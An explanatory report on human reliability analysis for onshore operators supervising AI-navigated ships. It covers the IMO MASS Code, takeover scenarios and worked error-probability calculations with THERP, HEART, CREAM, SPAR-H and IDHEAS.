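# Human reliability analysis for the remote supervision of AI ship navigation

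## What does a remote ship operator do, and what does human reliability analysis measure?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying how people can fail at a task, estimating how often they will, and finding ways to reduce those failures. Its best-known methods come from nuclear power stations. Researchers now apply them to a newer workplace, the onshore control room, where seafarers supervise software-navigated ships and take control when the software cannot handle a situation.

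The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, defined most of the terms in May 2026 in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. Its autonomous navigation system (the AI) navigates it under specified conditions without human intervention. A remote operations centre (ROC), called a shore control centre in older studies, is a place away from the ship from which some or all of its functions can be operated. The remote operator is the qualified person who works there.

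### One watch and one takeover

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a container ship is travelling at 14 knots along a coast at night with nobody on its bridge, and a remote operator is about to come on watch.

The operator first reviews the ship's position, voyage plan, traffic, weather, known defects and the state of the data link. IMO recommends allowing enough time for this before anyone accepts responsibility for a watch. Most of the job after that is monitoring, in which the operator compares what the ship is doing with the plan, and what the AI has plotted with what the radar and cameras show. The amount of information on display depends on the design of the control room. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes a Norwegian system that shows only the most critical information in normal running, so that one crew can follow several ships. When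 a ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to show the full situation.

A group of fishing boats lies almost stationary two nautical miles ahead of the ship. The AI finds no course that clears them all by the required distance, so it issues a takeover request, an alert that calls on the operator to take control. The operator first has to detect the alert. At 14 knots the ship will cover the two miles in about eight and a half minutes, and every later step uses up part of that time.

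Next, the operator diagnoses the situation by working out which ship it is, what the alert is about, and whether the picture on the screen is right. Suppose the radar shows five echoes and the camera shows four lights. The fifth echo may be an unlit boat or a false return from the waves, and the operator has to judge which is more likely. The operator then decides whether to slow down, stop, or pass to seaward. The international collision regulations (COLREG) apply whether a person or a program is steering, and they require a ship under power to keep clear of a vessel engaged in fishing. The operator chooses to slow down and turn to seaward.

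The operator now switches from supervising the AI to controlling the ship, which is the takeover in the strict sense. IMO wants the means of override to be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides. The ship should be controllable from only one place at a time, and displays in the ROC and on board should show which place that is. The operator then manoeuvres the ship with helm and engine orders, and checks that it responds and that the turn has not created a new close encounter.

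In the last step, once the ship is clear, the operator confirms that the AI's picture and plan fit the situation, hands control back to the AI and returns to monitoring. This step is easy to leave out of an analysis, but the operator can mistakenly believe during it that the AI is steering.

In an otherwise identical scenario, the AI has classed the unlit boat as wave clutter, so it treats the gap as clear, plots a course through it and raises no alert. This is an unannounced failure, one that the AI does not recognise or report. The operator must notice it unaided, and if that happens at 0.7 nautical miles, three minutes remain for the rest of the response. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, point out that the human error is called a failure to take over in both scenarios, but its mechanism differs.

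A ship also has a defence that needs no operator. When it can no longer stay within its operational envelope (the written description of what it can and cannot do), it should enter a fallback state, a predefined condition such as holding position. But something on board has to detect that the ship has left the envelope. Most of the alerts that IMO lists also depend on onboard detection, such as the alert that a critical system has exceeded its design limits or is about to exceed them. If the AI misinterprets the situation at sea while all its equipment works, it may trigger neither that alert nor the fallback.

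For the takeover itself, IMO asks that the operator have "ample time and sufficient information", but gives no figure for either. Analysts have to use HRA to work out how much time is ample for a given ship and control room.

### Controlling, supervising, and what "the AI" is made of

In direct remote control, the operator steers the ship much as an officer on the bridge would, but sends commands over a data link for the equipment to carry out. In supervision, the AI controls the ship and the operator watches. Cheng and colleagues call these the control loop and the supervisory loop. In a takeover, the operator moves from the supervisory loop to the control loop, and the AI reverts to ordinary automation that executes orders. An operator in direct control can misjudge or mishandle a situation, and a supervisor can also fail to notice it in the first place.

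The distinction applies to functions more than to whole ships. The IMO divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution and monitoring. Any of these may be autonomous or remotely operated, so one operator can supervise collision avoidance while editing the voyage plan by hand.

Supervision can be looser or tighter. The DFFAS+ Consortium, a Japanese group developing crewless ships, describes navigation as a sequence of information gathering, analysis, planning, approval and execution. It calls the operator "eyes on" when watching the process for a change of status, "minds on" when judging whether the system's output is sound, and "hands on" when working the controls. A "minds on" operator may only check the output or may also approve it. If the system waits for approval, an inattentive operator stalls the plan; otherwise,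 the ship carries on.

The AI usually combines machine learning with conventional calculation. Machine learning is used mostly for perception, where programs trained on many images pick out vessels in camera pictures. Cheng and colleagues also cite learned models that predict how a ship will move in wind, waves and current. Much of the rest is conventional calculation, such as tracking radar echoes, computing how close two ships will pass, and holding a course. For collision avoidance, a program often generates candidate courses and scores them against COLREG written out as rules, though researchers have also trained learned planners. The mix differs from one maker to another. This matters to the operator because the parts depend on one another's output. If a rule-following planner receives a wrong classification, it will apply the rules correctly to the wrong situation, and the screen may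 show no sign of the error.

### Where remote operations centres work in 2026

Large uncrewed cargo ships that cross oceans are still a longer-term prospect. According to Reiner's *Autonomy Offshore* (2026), the current market is for smaller craft that survey seabeds, inspect pipelines and cables, and monitor wind farms. One Norwegian example is Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre uncrewed vessel that maps and inspects the seabed. Krogness puts the saving in crew at 75%. In Singapore, the marine survey firm OMS Geometra opened a remote operations centre (ROC) in September 2026, where certified master mariners pilot uncrewed vessels and keep a continuous watch, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026). A month earlier, CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations* (2026) reported that the port authority and the survey company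 Ocean Infinity planned trials in Singapore's port waters.

Ocean Infinity also runs coastal surveillance in the Middle East, where one onshore centre oversees several vessels at once. Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, writes that operators there monitor activity and "intervene when required". Haagensen is an executive of the company and does not report how many times operators have intervened.

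Japan has gone furthest with ferries and cargo ships. The Nippon Foundation (2026) reported that four vessels in MEGURI2040, a programme it launched in 2020, had passed government inspection as autonomous ships by 25 March 2026. They are a passenger ferry, two container ships and a ro-ro ship, which carries wheeled cargo. The larger container ship, the 134.9-metre Genbu, entered regular service between Kobe and Tokyo on 30 January, according to The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships*. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* describes how shore centres monitor all four vessels by satellite. The shipping company NYK (2026) lists two types of centre, a permanent one and a mobile one designed for disaster response. The mobile centre supported the 942-ton ferry Olympia Dream Seto in a December 2025 demonstration, according to The Nippon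 Foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* (2026).

In Norway, the electric cargo vessel Marit was built to cross the Oslofjord with nobody aboard, but in July 2026 it still carried two people while awaiting final approval. Krogness notes that they can take control if necessary. A ship may therefore have both a ROC and a crew aboard, and an analyst has to ask which of them is expected to act. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, sees the industry moving from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards a spectrum of supervised and remotely supported operation. Kei is a vice president of ABS, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships.

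### The standing of the MASS Code, and the older scale

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the voluntary MASS Code at its 111th session, held from 13 to 22 May 2026, and invited governments to apply it from 1 July. IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. That date may slip, as several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead (*Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*). The working group that drafted the text acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption.

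Before then, IMO plans an experience-building phase, in which governments and industry report how the voluntary Code works in practice. The committee agreed in May to hold one, but its working group ran out of time to design it, so the framework, a reporting template and the specification of a data repository were left to the 112th session. According to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), that session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of 5 December the committee has not decided on any of them.

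The Code applies only to cargo ships that fall under chapter I of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), broadly those of 500 gross tons and over on international voyages. It therefore doesn't formally cover much of the remote supervision taking place in 2026, including that of small survey craft and Japan's coastal ships and passenger ferry. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable, and Japan approved its four ships under domestic rules.

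Many HRA studies predate the Code and sort ships by an older scale of four degrees, which IMO drew up for a review of its own rules that began in 2018:

- Degree one: seafarers on board run the ship with the help of automated processes and decision support.
- Degree two: people control the ship from another location, with seafarers still on board.
- Degree three: people control the ship from another location, with no seafarers on board.
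- Degree four: the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The scale fits supervised ships badly, because a crewless ship that steers itself while an operator watches has features of both degree three and degree four. Authors have placed such ships in one or the other. In the Code, IMO instead uses modes of operation, which specify whether each function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether there are persons on board. The mode can change between phases of a voyage. Press reports describe the Japanese ships as "Level 4", but that term comes from the scale for self-driving cars, where it means full automation within set limits, and is different from IMO's degree four.

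### What the analysis measures

The central quantity in HRA is the human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion when it is required. The simplest way to estimate it is to count how often people fail on such occasions.

HEP = number of failures ÷ number of opportunities to fail

Suppose that operators in a simulator receive 200 takeover requests and on 6 occasions take control too late. The HEP for "take control in time after a request" is 6 ÷ 200, or 0.03. (These figures, and those below, are invented for illustration.)

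This probability is per occasion, so the analyst also needs to know how often the occasion arises to estimate failures per year. If a ship requests 40 takeovers a year and each has a 0.03 probability of being late, there would be 1.2 late takeovers a year on average. Few of those would end in a collision, since the other vessel may move or the ship may enter its fallback state.

An average HEP can also hide differences between conditions. Suppose that in 100 of the 200 trials the operators had sixty seconds to respond and failed once, and in the other 100 they had twenty seconds and failed five times. The HEP is 0.01 in the first condition and 0.05 in the second, so an HEP means little when quoted without its conditions. Available time is here a performance shaping factor (PSF), a condition that raises or lowers an error probability. Interface quality is another. Cheng and colleagues chose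 experience, boredom, task complexity, available time and pre-warning as the PSFs for their study of ship takeovers.

With few trials, an operator may record no failures even though the HEP is above zero. An operator who fails one time in ten, for example, would complete twenty trials without a failure about 12% of the time.

Operator failures, and the opportunities for them, are hard even to count when the AI fails without warning. In a simulator, the experimenter knows when the AI has gone wrong. But at sea, if both the AI and the operator overlook a boat that then happens to move away, nobody records a failure or an opportunity. IMO has yet to draw up a reporting template, which could improve the count for announced takeovers if operators use it to log successful takeovers as well as failed ones.

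### The steps of an analysis

Cheng and colleagues list eight steps that current HRA methods share. Applied to the ship and the fishing boats, they run as follows.

1. Problem definition. The analyst fixes the ship, the mode of operation and the event: a takeover at night, on a coastal passage, by one operator.
2. Task analysis. The analyst breaks the work into its parts, from noticing the request to handing back.
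3. Human error identification. For each part, the analyst asks what could go wrong. The operator might miss the request, select the wrong ship or turn too late.
4. Representation. A diagram combines these errors with equipment failures and shows which combinations end in an accident.
5. Quantification. Each error receives an HEP, adjusted for the PSFs.
6. Impact assessment. The analyst works out how much each error adds to the total risk.
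7. Error reduction. The team looks for changes to the alarms, the screens, the training or the staffing that would lower the largest contributions.
8. Documentation and quality assurance. The analyst writes down the assumptions so that others can check them.

An example shows how the later steps connect. Suppose the operator has a 0.01 chance of missing the request, a 0.02 chance of misdiagnosing the situation, and a 0.03 chance of manoeuvring too late. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97), or about 0.059. Halving the chance of a missed request, perhaps with a louder alarm, reduces the total to 0.054. Halving the chance of a late manoeuvre reduces it to 0.044. With these numbers, money would be better spent on earlier requests or a quicker way of taking the helm than on a louder alarm. Independence is a strong assumption, however,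 because an operator who notices the request late is also more likely to turn late.

These methods developed in nuclear power. By the 1970s engineers were calculating the probability of reactor accidents from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but they also needed to include the probability of operator error. Accidents made this need clearer. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. Cheng and colleagues note that many HRA methods followed serious nuclear accidents that involved human error. Nuclear control rooms were also well suited to this research because their crews work from written procedures and train in full-scale simulators, where an analyst can list the steps and watch people carry them out. A remote operator has similar screens and alarms, but the task changes from one moment to the next with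 what the AI can handle, and there are hardly any accident records from which to estimate error rates.

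## How do the standard methods turn a task into an error probability?

Because there are so few accident records, an analyst usually looks up a published human error probability (HEP) for a similar task and adjusts it for the operator's working conditions. The methods differ in how finely they divide the task, which conditions they consider, and how they combine the effects of those conditions.

Dozens of such methods exist. *Review of human error assessment methods* (de Abreu, Martins and colleagues, 2023) examines five traditional ones that might help in designing a ROC. The simplest is TESEO, an Italian method from 1980, which multiplies five numbers and has no guidance on uncertainty. The other four are THERP, HEART, CREAM and SPAR-H.

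### THERP

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) divides a task into small steps and gives each step its own human error probability (HEP). Its manual is Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann completed in 1983. They wrote it so that engineers could include operator errors in nuclear risk assessments, and so that readers could recognise equipment and procedures that make errors more likely.

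The analyst draws the task as a tree that forks at each step into success and failure, and assigns each failure branch an HEP from the handbook's tables or by judgement. To find the chance that the whole task succeeds, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along the path where every step succeeds.

Suppose a remote operator must respond to an alert, diagnose the problem within ten minutes, and then select the right control. The handbook gives a probability of 0.0001 for failing to respond to a single alarm, 0.1 for failing to diagnose an abnormal event within ten minutes, and 0.003 for selecting the wrong control from a group of similar ones distinguished only by their labels. The probability of success is 0.9999 × 0.9 × 0.997, or 0.897, so the probability of failure is 0.103. These values are for nuclear control rooms and are used here only to show the arithmetic.

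Almost all of that 0.103 comes from diagnosis, which in THERP depends heavily on time. The handbook's probability of failed diagnosis falls from 0.1 at ten minutes to 0.01 at twenty and 0.001 at thirty, so an alert that came ten minutes earlier would cut the total in the example to 0.013. If a colleague caught nine out of ten wrong control selections, the analyst would draw this as a recovery branch, leading from the failure back to the successful path. The chance of an uncorrected wrong selection would drop from 0.003 to 0.0003, but the total would drop only to 0.100.

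The analyst then adjusts the HEPs for PSFs. The handbook has multipliers for stress and experience. For a skilled operator under a heavy workload, the analyst doubles the HEP of a step-by-step task and multiplies the HEP of a task with changing demands by five. De Abreu and colleagues point out that for many other PSFs, analysts must decide the size of the effect themselves.

Swain and Guttmann treated each tabulated HEP as the median of a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. An "error factor" sets the distribution's width. With an HEP of 0.01 and an error factor of 10, the analyst is 90% confident that the true value lies between 0.001 and 0.1. Because of the long tail, the mean is about 0.027, nearly three times the tabulated figure. The difference matters when an analyst compares a THERP value with one from a method that reports means.

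### Dependence between failures

Multiplying HEPs along a tree is correct only if each one is conditional on the events before it. Suppose a remote operator overlooks an unlit boat on the radar, and a colleague then checks the same screen. If each would miss the boat one time in a hundred, and the two checks are independent, both miss it one time in ten thousand. But the two share a display, probably had the same training, and may both expect the AI to be right, so the true probability that both miss it is probably higher.

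Swain and Guttmann dealt with this by defining five levels of dependence. The analyst chooses a level from how close the two tasks are in time and place and how closely their functions are related. A formula then gives the probability that the second task fails, given that the first has failed. In the table below, *k* is the HEP of the second task on its own, and the numbers are for the two people at the radar, each with an HEP of 0.01.

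| Dependence | Chance that the second fails if the first has failed | With *k* = 0.01 | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) ÷ 20 | 0.0595 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) ÷ 7 | 0.151 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + *k*) ÷ 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Even low dependence makes a double failure six times as likely as independence would. Under the formulas, the chance that the colleague fails after the operator has failed cannot drop below 1/20 at low dependence or 1/2 at high dependence, however good the colleague is. If an analyst judges dependence to be high, a second check can therefore at best halve the estimated risk.

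These numbers have a weak basis. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that Swain and Guttmann gave no documented technical basis for them and recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have instead used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park rewrite the five formulas as one:

Chance that the second fails if the first has failed = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

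Here *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Swain and Guttmann's low, moderate and high levels correspond to 0.05, 0.143 and 0.5. This form of the formula lets researchers estimate *a* from simulator data by counting how often people who fail one action also fail the next.

Yang and Park tried this with students who were raising the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. They used students because professional operators hardly ever made a mistake on the simplified simulator. For the eight pairs of actions they list, the estimates of *a* range from 0.20 to 1, all above the value for moderate dependence. But each estimate is based on only one or two of the 12 to 16 participants failing both actions. In one of the two pairs with an estimate of 1, a single student failed the first action and then the second. Yang and Park also had to take *k* from SPAR-H because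 they could not measure an error rate free of earlier influences. They call the analysis preliminary, and it is too small to replace the old values.

Yang and Park also looked for conditions that go with stronger dependence. Dependence was weaker when the two actions used different areas of the display, as an analyst would expect, but stronger when they involved different kinds of mental work. They suggest that such pairs may be consecutive phases of one task, such as a diagnosis followed by its execution. A takeover has that structure, so an analyst should hesitate to treat its diagnosis and manoeuvre as independent just because they look like different activities.

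### HEART

A THERP analysis can take a long time because the analyst must assign an HEP to every small step. Jerry Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985 as a quicker method for any industry. The analyst matches the whole task to one of nine generic task types, each with a nominal HEP and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Generic task type, paraphrased | Nominal HEP | Range |
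|---|---|---|
| A. Wholly unfamiliar, done fast, with no idea of the consequences | 0.55 | 0.35–0.97 |
| B. Changing a system's state in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 | 0.14–0.42 |
| C. Complex, needing much understanding and skill | 0.16 | 0.12–0.28 |
| D. Fairly simple, done fast or with little attention | 0.09 | 0.06–0.13 |
| E. Routine, practised and rapid, needing little skill | 0.02 | 0.007–0.045 |
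| F. Changing a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008–0.007 |
| G. Very familiar, well designed and highly practised | 0.0004 | 0.00008–0.009 |
| H. Responding to a system command, with an automated supervisor that interprets the system's state accurately | 0.00002 | 0.000006–0.0009 |
| M. None of the above | 0.03 | 0.008–0.11 |

The analyst then picks from a list of 38 error-producing conditions, which are HEART's version of PSFs. Each has a maximum multiplier, such as 17 for an unfamiliar situation or 11 for a shortage of time. Since a condition is rarely present at full strength, the analyst gives it a weight between 0 and 1, and calculates:

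HEP = nominal HEP × [(multiplier − 1) × weight + 1] × the same term for each further condition

A shortage of time with a weight of 0.2, for example, contributes a factor of (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1, or 3. With a weight of zero, it contributes a factor of 1 and has no effect. The analyst gets an uncertainty range for the result by putting both ends of the nominal range through the same calculation.

The multipliers come from published experiments. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (2016), Bell and Williams checked them against some 25,000 papers and other sources, of which 180 met their criteria for usable error data. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, revised six, and proposed two new ones. A condition could stay unchanged either because new evidence supported it or because no new evidence challenged it, so the 32 were not necessarily all supported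 by new evidence. Some multipliers rest on very little evidence. For example, Bell and Williams raised the one for having more people in the team than the task needs from 1.03 to 1.2 after finding a single new study, in which learner drivers were 1.29 times as likely to fail their test when another candidate was in the car.

Their two new conditions are time of day, which is relevant to night watches, and distraction. They estimate that the best and worst times of day differ by a factor of about 2.4, with reliability highest at around 16:00 and lowest at around 03:00. They give distraction a multiplier of up to 4, and boredom a much smaller one of about 1.4.

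### CREAM

Erik Hollnagel published the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) in 1998. He thought that earlier methods lacked a sound theory of how people think and act, and that their multipliers did not account for how working conditions affect one another. In the basic version, the analyst first rates the situation and does not assign separate HEPs to the operator's individual actions.

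The analyst decides whether each of nine "common performance conditions" improves reliability, reduces it or makes no significant difference. The conditions are the organisation, the working environment, the interface, the procedures, the number of simultaneous goals, the available time, the time of day, training and experience, and the quality of collaboration in the crew. Some neutral ratings may then change because of the others. For instance, if the organisation and the training both reduce reliability, the analyst also counts crew collaboration as reducing it, even if it looked neutral on its own.

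The analyst counts the conditions that improve reliability and those that reduce it, and looks up the two totals on a chart. This gives one of four "control modes", which describe how far ahead the operator is thinking. Each mode has its own range of HEPs:

- Strategic (0.000005 to 0.01): the operator has time to plan ahead and to consider wider goals.
- Tactical (0.001 to 0.1): the operator follows known rules or procedures.
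- Opportunistic (0.01 to 0.5): the operator reacts to whatever stands out, with little planning.
- Scrambled (0.1 to 1): the operator's choice of action is close to random, as in a panic.

The ranges are wide and overlap, so an HEP of 0.05 would fit either tactical or opportunistic control. They are precise enough to screen for tasks that need a closer look, but not to compare two similar control room designs.

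For closer analysis, an extended version uses Hollnagel's list of 13 ways in which observation, interpretation, planning or execution can fail, each with a nominal probability and a 5th-to-95th-percentile range. The nominal probability is 0.2 for a faulty diagnosis (range 0.09 to 0.6) and 0.003 for an action at the wrong time (range 0.001 to 0.009). The analyst picks the most likely failure for each step and multiplies its probability by weights for the nine conditions. Continuously inadequate time has a weight of 5, which on its own would raise the probability of a faulty diagnosis from 0.2 to 1.

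Small differences in rating can also change the control mode assigned to a situation. Ahn (2022), in *Development of a human reliability assessment framework addressing specific needs and requirements*, combined CREAM with fuzzy sets, which let a condition belong partly to one rating and partly to the next. Ahn also used a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with conditional probabilities, to represent how the conditions influence each other and the control mode. Ahn applied this approach to emergency steering aboard a ship, once with one expert's ratings and once with a group's.

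### SPAR-H

The Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis method (SPAR-H) is a shorter procedure that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). David Gertman, Harold Blackman and colleagues published its manual in 2005. The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis has a nominal HEP of 0.01 and action has one of 0.001. If the task involves both, the analyst calculates an HEP for each and adds them. The analyst rates eight PSFs, calculates the HEP, adjusts it for dependence on earlier failures using THERP's formulas, and checks that the result is not implausibly low.

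Boring and Blackman explain that the levels of each PSF typically represent nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance, with a few levels for better-than-normal conditions. These are the multipliers for diagnosis while a plant is running:

| PSF | Conditions that raise the HEP | Conditions that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate: failure certain; barely adequate: ×10 | Extra: ×0.1; expansive: ×0.01 |
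| Stress | Extreme: ×5; high: ×2 | None |
| Complexity | High: ×5; moderate: ×2 | Obvious diagnosis: ×0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low: ×10 | High: ×0.5 |
| Procedures | None: ×50; incomplete: ×20; poor: ×5 | Designed for diagnosis: ×0.5 |
| Interface | Missing or misleading: ×50; poor: ×10 | Good: ×0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit: failure certain; degraded: ×5 | None |
| Work processes | Poor: ×2 | Good: ×0.8 |

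Multipliers this large can easily give a probability above 1. A misleading interface and low experience together would raise the diagnosis HEP to 0.01 × 50 × 10, or 5. TESEO's authors simply capped such results at 1. In SPAR-H, when three or more PSFs are worse than nominal, the analyst uses an adjustment formula, in which *M* is the product of all eight multipliers:

HEP = (nominal HEP × *M*) ÷ [nominal HEP × (*M* − 1) + 1]

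The formula multiplies the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success), whereas the simpler calculation multiplies the probability itself. Odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1. However, the rule about three PSFs has the odd side effect that adding a third bad condition can leave the HEP almost unchanged. Barely adequate time and extreme stress give an HEP of 0.50 without adjustment. If the analyst then adds poor work processes, *M* doubles from 50 to 100, but the third bad condition also triggers the formula, and the HEP is still 0.50.

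Gertman and colleagues chose to represent uncertainty with a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, and set its mean equal to the calculated HEP. A lognormal distribution can exceed 1. For example, an HEP of 0.25 with an error factor of 5 would have an upper bound of 1.25.

### One takeover through two methods

In a variation on the earlier container ship example, the takeover request arrives when the fishing boats are only one nautical mile away. At 14 knots, this leaves a little over four minutes. The manoeuvre will use about half of that, so the operator has roughly two minutes for a diagnosis that would normally take three. The operator is under pressure, and the radar and the camera show different numbers of boats.

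In SPAR-H, two-thirds of the normal time counts as "barely adequate" (×10). The analyst also rates stress as high (×2) and complexity as moderate (×2), and leaves the other five PSFs at nominal. *M* is then 40:

Unadjusted HEP = 0.01 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 0.40

Adjusted HEP = 0.40 ÷ (0.01 × 39 + 1) = 0.40 ÷ 1.39 = 0.29

Three PSFs are worse than nominal, so the error probability to report is 0.29, which covers diagnosis only. If the same ratings applied to the manoeuvre, it would add 0.038, for a total of about 0.33.

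In HEART, the analyst decides that a takeover is a change of system state, made by following procedures and with some checking. This is type F, with a nominal HEP of 0.003. Three error-producing conditions apply:

- Unfamiliarity (×17, weight 0.2): 16 × 0.2 + 1 = 4.2
- Shortage of time (×11, weight 0.2): 10 × 0.2 + 1 = 3.0
- Information overload (×6, weight 0.3): 5 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.5

HEP = 0.003 × 4.2 × 3.0 × 2.5 = 0.0945

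HEART gives a probability of operator failure of about one in eleven, and SPAR-H gives more than one in four for diagnosis alone. If a ship had ten such hurried takeovers a year, an analyst would predict about one failure using HEART and about three using SPAR-H. The SPAR-H estimate lies above the HEART estimate's range of 0.025 to 0.22.

Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from their nominal HEPs. SPAR-H's nominal HEP for diagnosis is more than three times HEART's for task type F, whereas the combined multipliers are fairly close, at 40 and 31.5. The nominal HEPs also cover different tasks. SPAR-H's is for working out what is happening and HEART's is for carrying out a whole procedure, and neither was measured on people taking over ships.

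The agreement between the multipliers is partly a coincidence. Time has a similar maximum effect in both methods, but the SPAR-H analyst applied all of it and the HEART analyst only a fifth. With a weight of 1 for time, the HEART estimate would be 0.35, higher than SPAR-H's. The multipliers also represent different conditions. In HEART, the analyst can count a rare situation as unfamiliar even for a well-trained operator. SPAR-H's closest equivalent is low experience, which the manual defines as less than six months. The SPAR-H analyst assumed a more experienced operator and left that PSF at nominal. A "low" rating would have raised the HEP to 0.80.

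The analyst's choice of category can matter even more. If the operator had the full three minutes, the SPAR-H analyst would rate time as nominal, and the estimate would drop from 0.29 to 0.04. In HEART, the choice of task type has the largest effect. An analyst could reasonably argue that a takeover is a complex task that needs much understanding and skill (type C). The same three conditions would then give 5.04, which is above 1 and so has to be read as certain failure. Another analyst might classify the takeover as a response to a system command, with an automated supervisor interpreting the situation (type H), and get 0.0006. Type H would be hard to defend when the AI has just failed to find a safe course, but an analyst could easily choose it because its description mentions a "system command".

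The analyst therefore takes the nominal HEPs, multipliers and formulas from the manuals but supplies nearly everything that connects them to the ship. Here that included the time a diagnosis normally takes, the ratings for stress and complexity, HEART's task type, and all three of its weights. The analyst also decided what to leave out. If the takeover had happened at 03:00, applying Bell and Williams' time-of-day multiplier at full weight would have raised the HEART estimate from 0.09 to 0.23. Reporting only the final HEP hides these decisions, so readers also need to see the ratings and the reasons for them.

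Using two methods takes little extra work and shows which judgements matter. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods Selection Guidance for NASA* (Chandler, Chang and colleagues, 2006) includes guidelines for choosing either a single method or a pair. Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence if they share a source. Many SPAR-H multipliers derive from THERP's tables, so those two methods would tend to agree even if the tables were wrong.

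### What Petro-HRA, Phoenix and IDHEAS add

Petro-HRA is a version of SPAR-H for the oil and gas industry, developed in Norway and published as a guideline in 2017. It drops the split between diagnosis and action, which is hard to draw in practice, and gives every task a nominal HEP of 0.01. It also replaces two PSFs, fitness for duty and work processes, with three new ones, teamwork, the physical working environment, and attitudes to safety and management support, bringing the total to nine. Much of the guideline covers the work before the calculation, such as interviewing operators and analysing the task, so that the analyst has evidence for each rating.

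Phoenix, which Nsimah Ekanem, Ali Mosleh and Song-Hua Shen described in 2016, has three connected layers. The analyst draws a tree of the ways a crew might respond to an event, then breaks each failure in the tree into specific failures to gather information, decide or act. A Bayesian network connects these failures to their underlying causes, so one poor display can raise the probability of both a missed alert and a wrong diagnosis. This shared cause accounts for part of the dependence between the two errors, so the analyst doesn't have to choose that part from five levels.

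The NRC's own newer method is the Integrated Human Event Analysis System, or IDHEAS. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021), in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, set out the general framework. A version for routine use followed in Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. The analyst considers five mental functions: detecting, understanding, deciding, acting, and coordinating between teams. The calculation separates two ways to fail. The operator may run out of time while doing everything correctly, or may make a mistake even with enough time:

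HEP = 1 − (1 − chance of running out of time) × (1 − chance of a mistake)

To estimate the first part, the analyst compares the time available with the spread of times that operators need. Suppose response times are normally distributed, with a mean of two minutes and a standard deviation of 30 seconds, and the operator has three minutes to respond. About 2.3% of responses would then be too slow. If the chance of a mistake is 0.05, the HEP is 1 − 0.977 × 0.95, or 0.072. When simulator timings are available, this method is a clear improvement on choosing between "nominal" and "barely adequate". The analyst can also see whether a faster procedure or a clearer display would help more.

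In IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst also combines the conditions differently, mostly adding their effects instead of multiplying them as in HEART and SPAR-H. The analyst starts with 1 and adds the amount by which each factor exceeds 1. For the three HEART factors of 4.2, 3.0 and 2.5, this would give 7.7 instead of 31.5, lowering the HEART estimate from 0.09 to 0.02. The lower figure isn't an IDHEAS result, since the factors come from HEART, but it shows that the rule for combining conditions can matter as much as the conditions themselves. The NRC has compiled tables of human-error data to support IDHEAS, including one on the combined effects of several conditions and others on task times, dependence and recovery from error.

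Its approach to dependence has also changed. In older models, the analyst looks for features that two failures share, such as the same crew or location. The NRC says that in the new model, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the context for what follows. For example, a remote operator who mistakes an unlit boat for wave clutter will choose a course based on a wrong picture, and will have less time to turn after discovering the mistake. The analyst estimates the probability of error in the later steps under those conditions.

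## How are the operator's possible errors identified?

Every calculation in HRA starts from a list of things the operator might do wrong, and an error missing from the list has, in effect, a probability of zero. In an earlier example, an operator's three possible errors gave a total failure probability of about 0.059. Suppose this operator supervises three ships and also has a 0.05 chance of sending the order to the wrong one. The total is then 0.106, and better data on the first three errors would not show that the fourth was missing.

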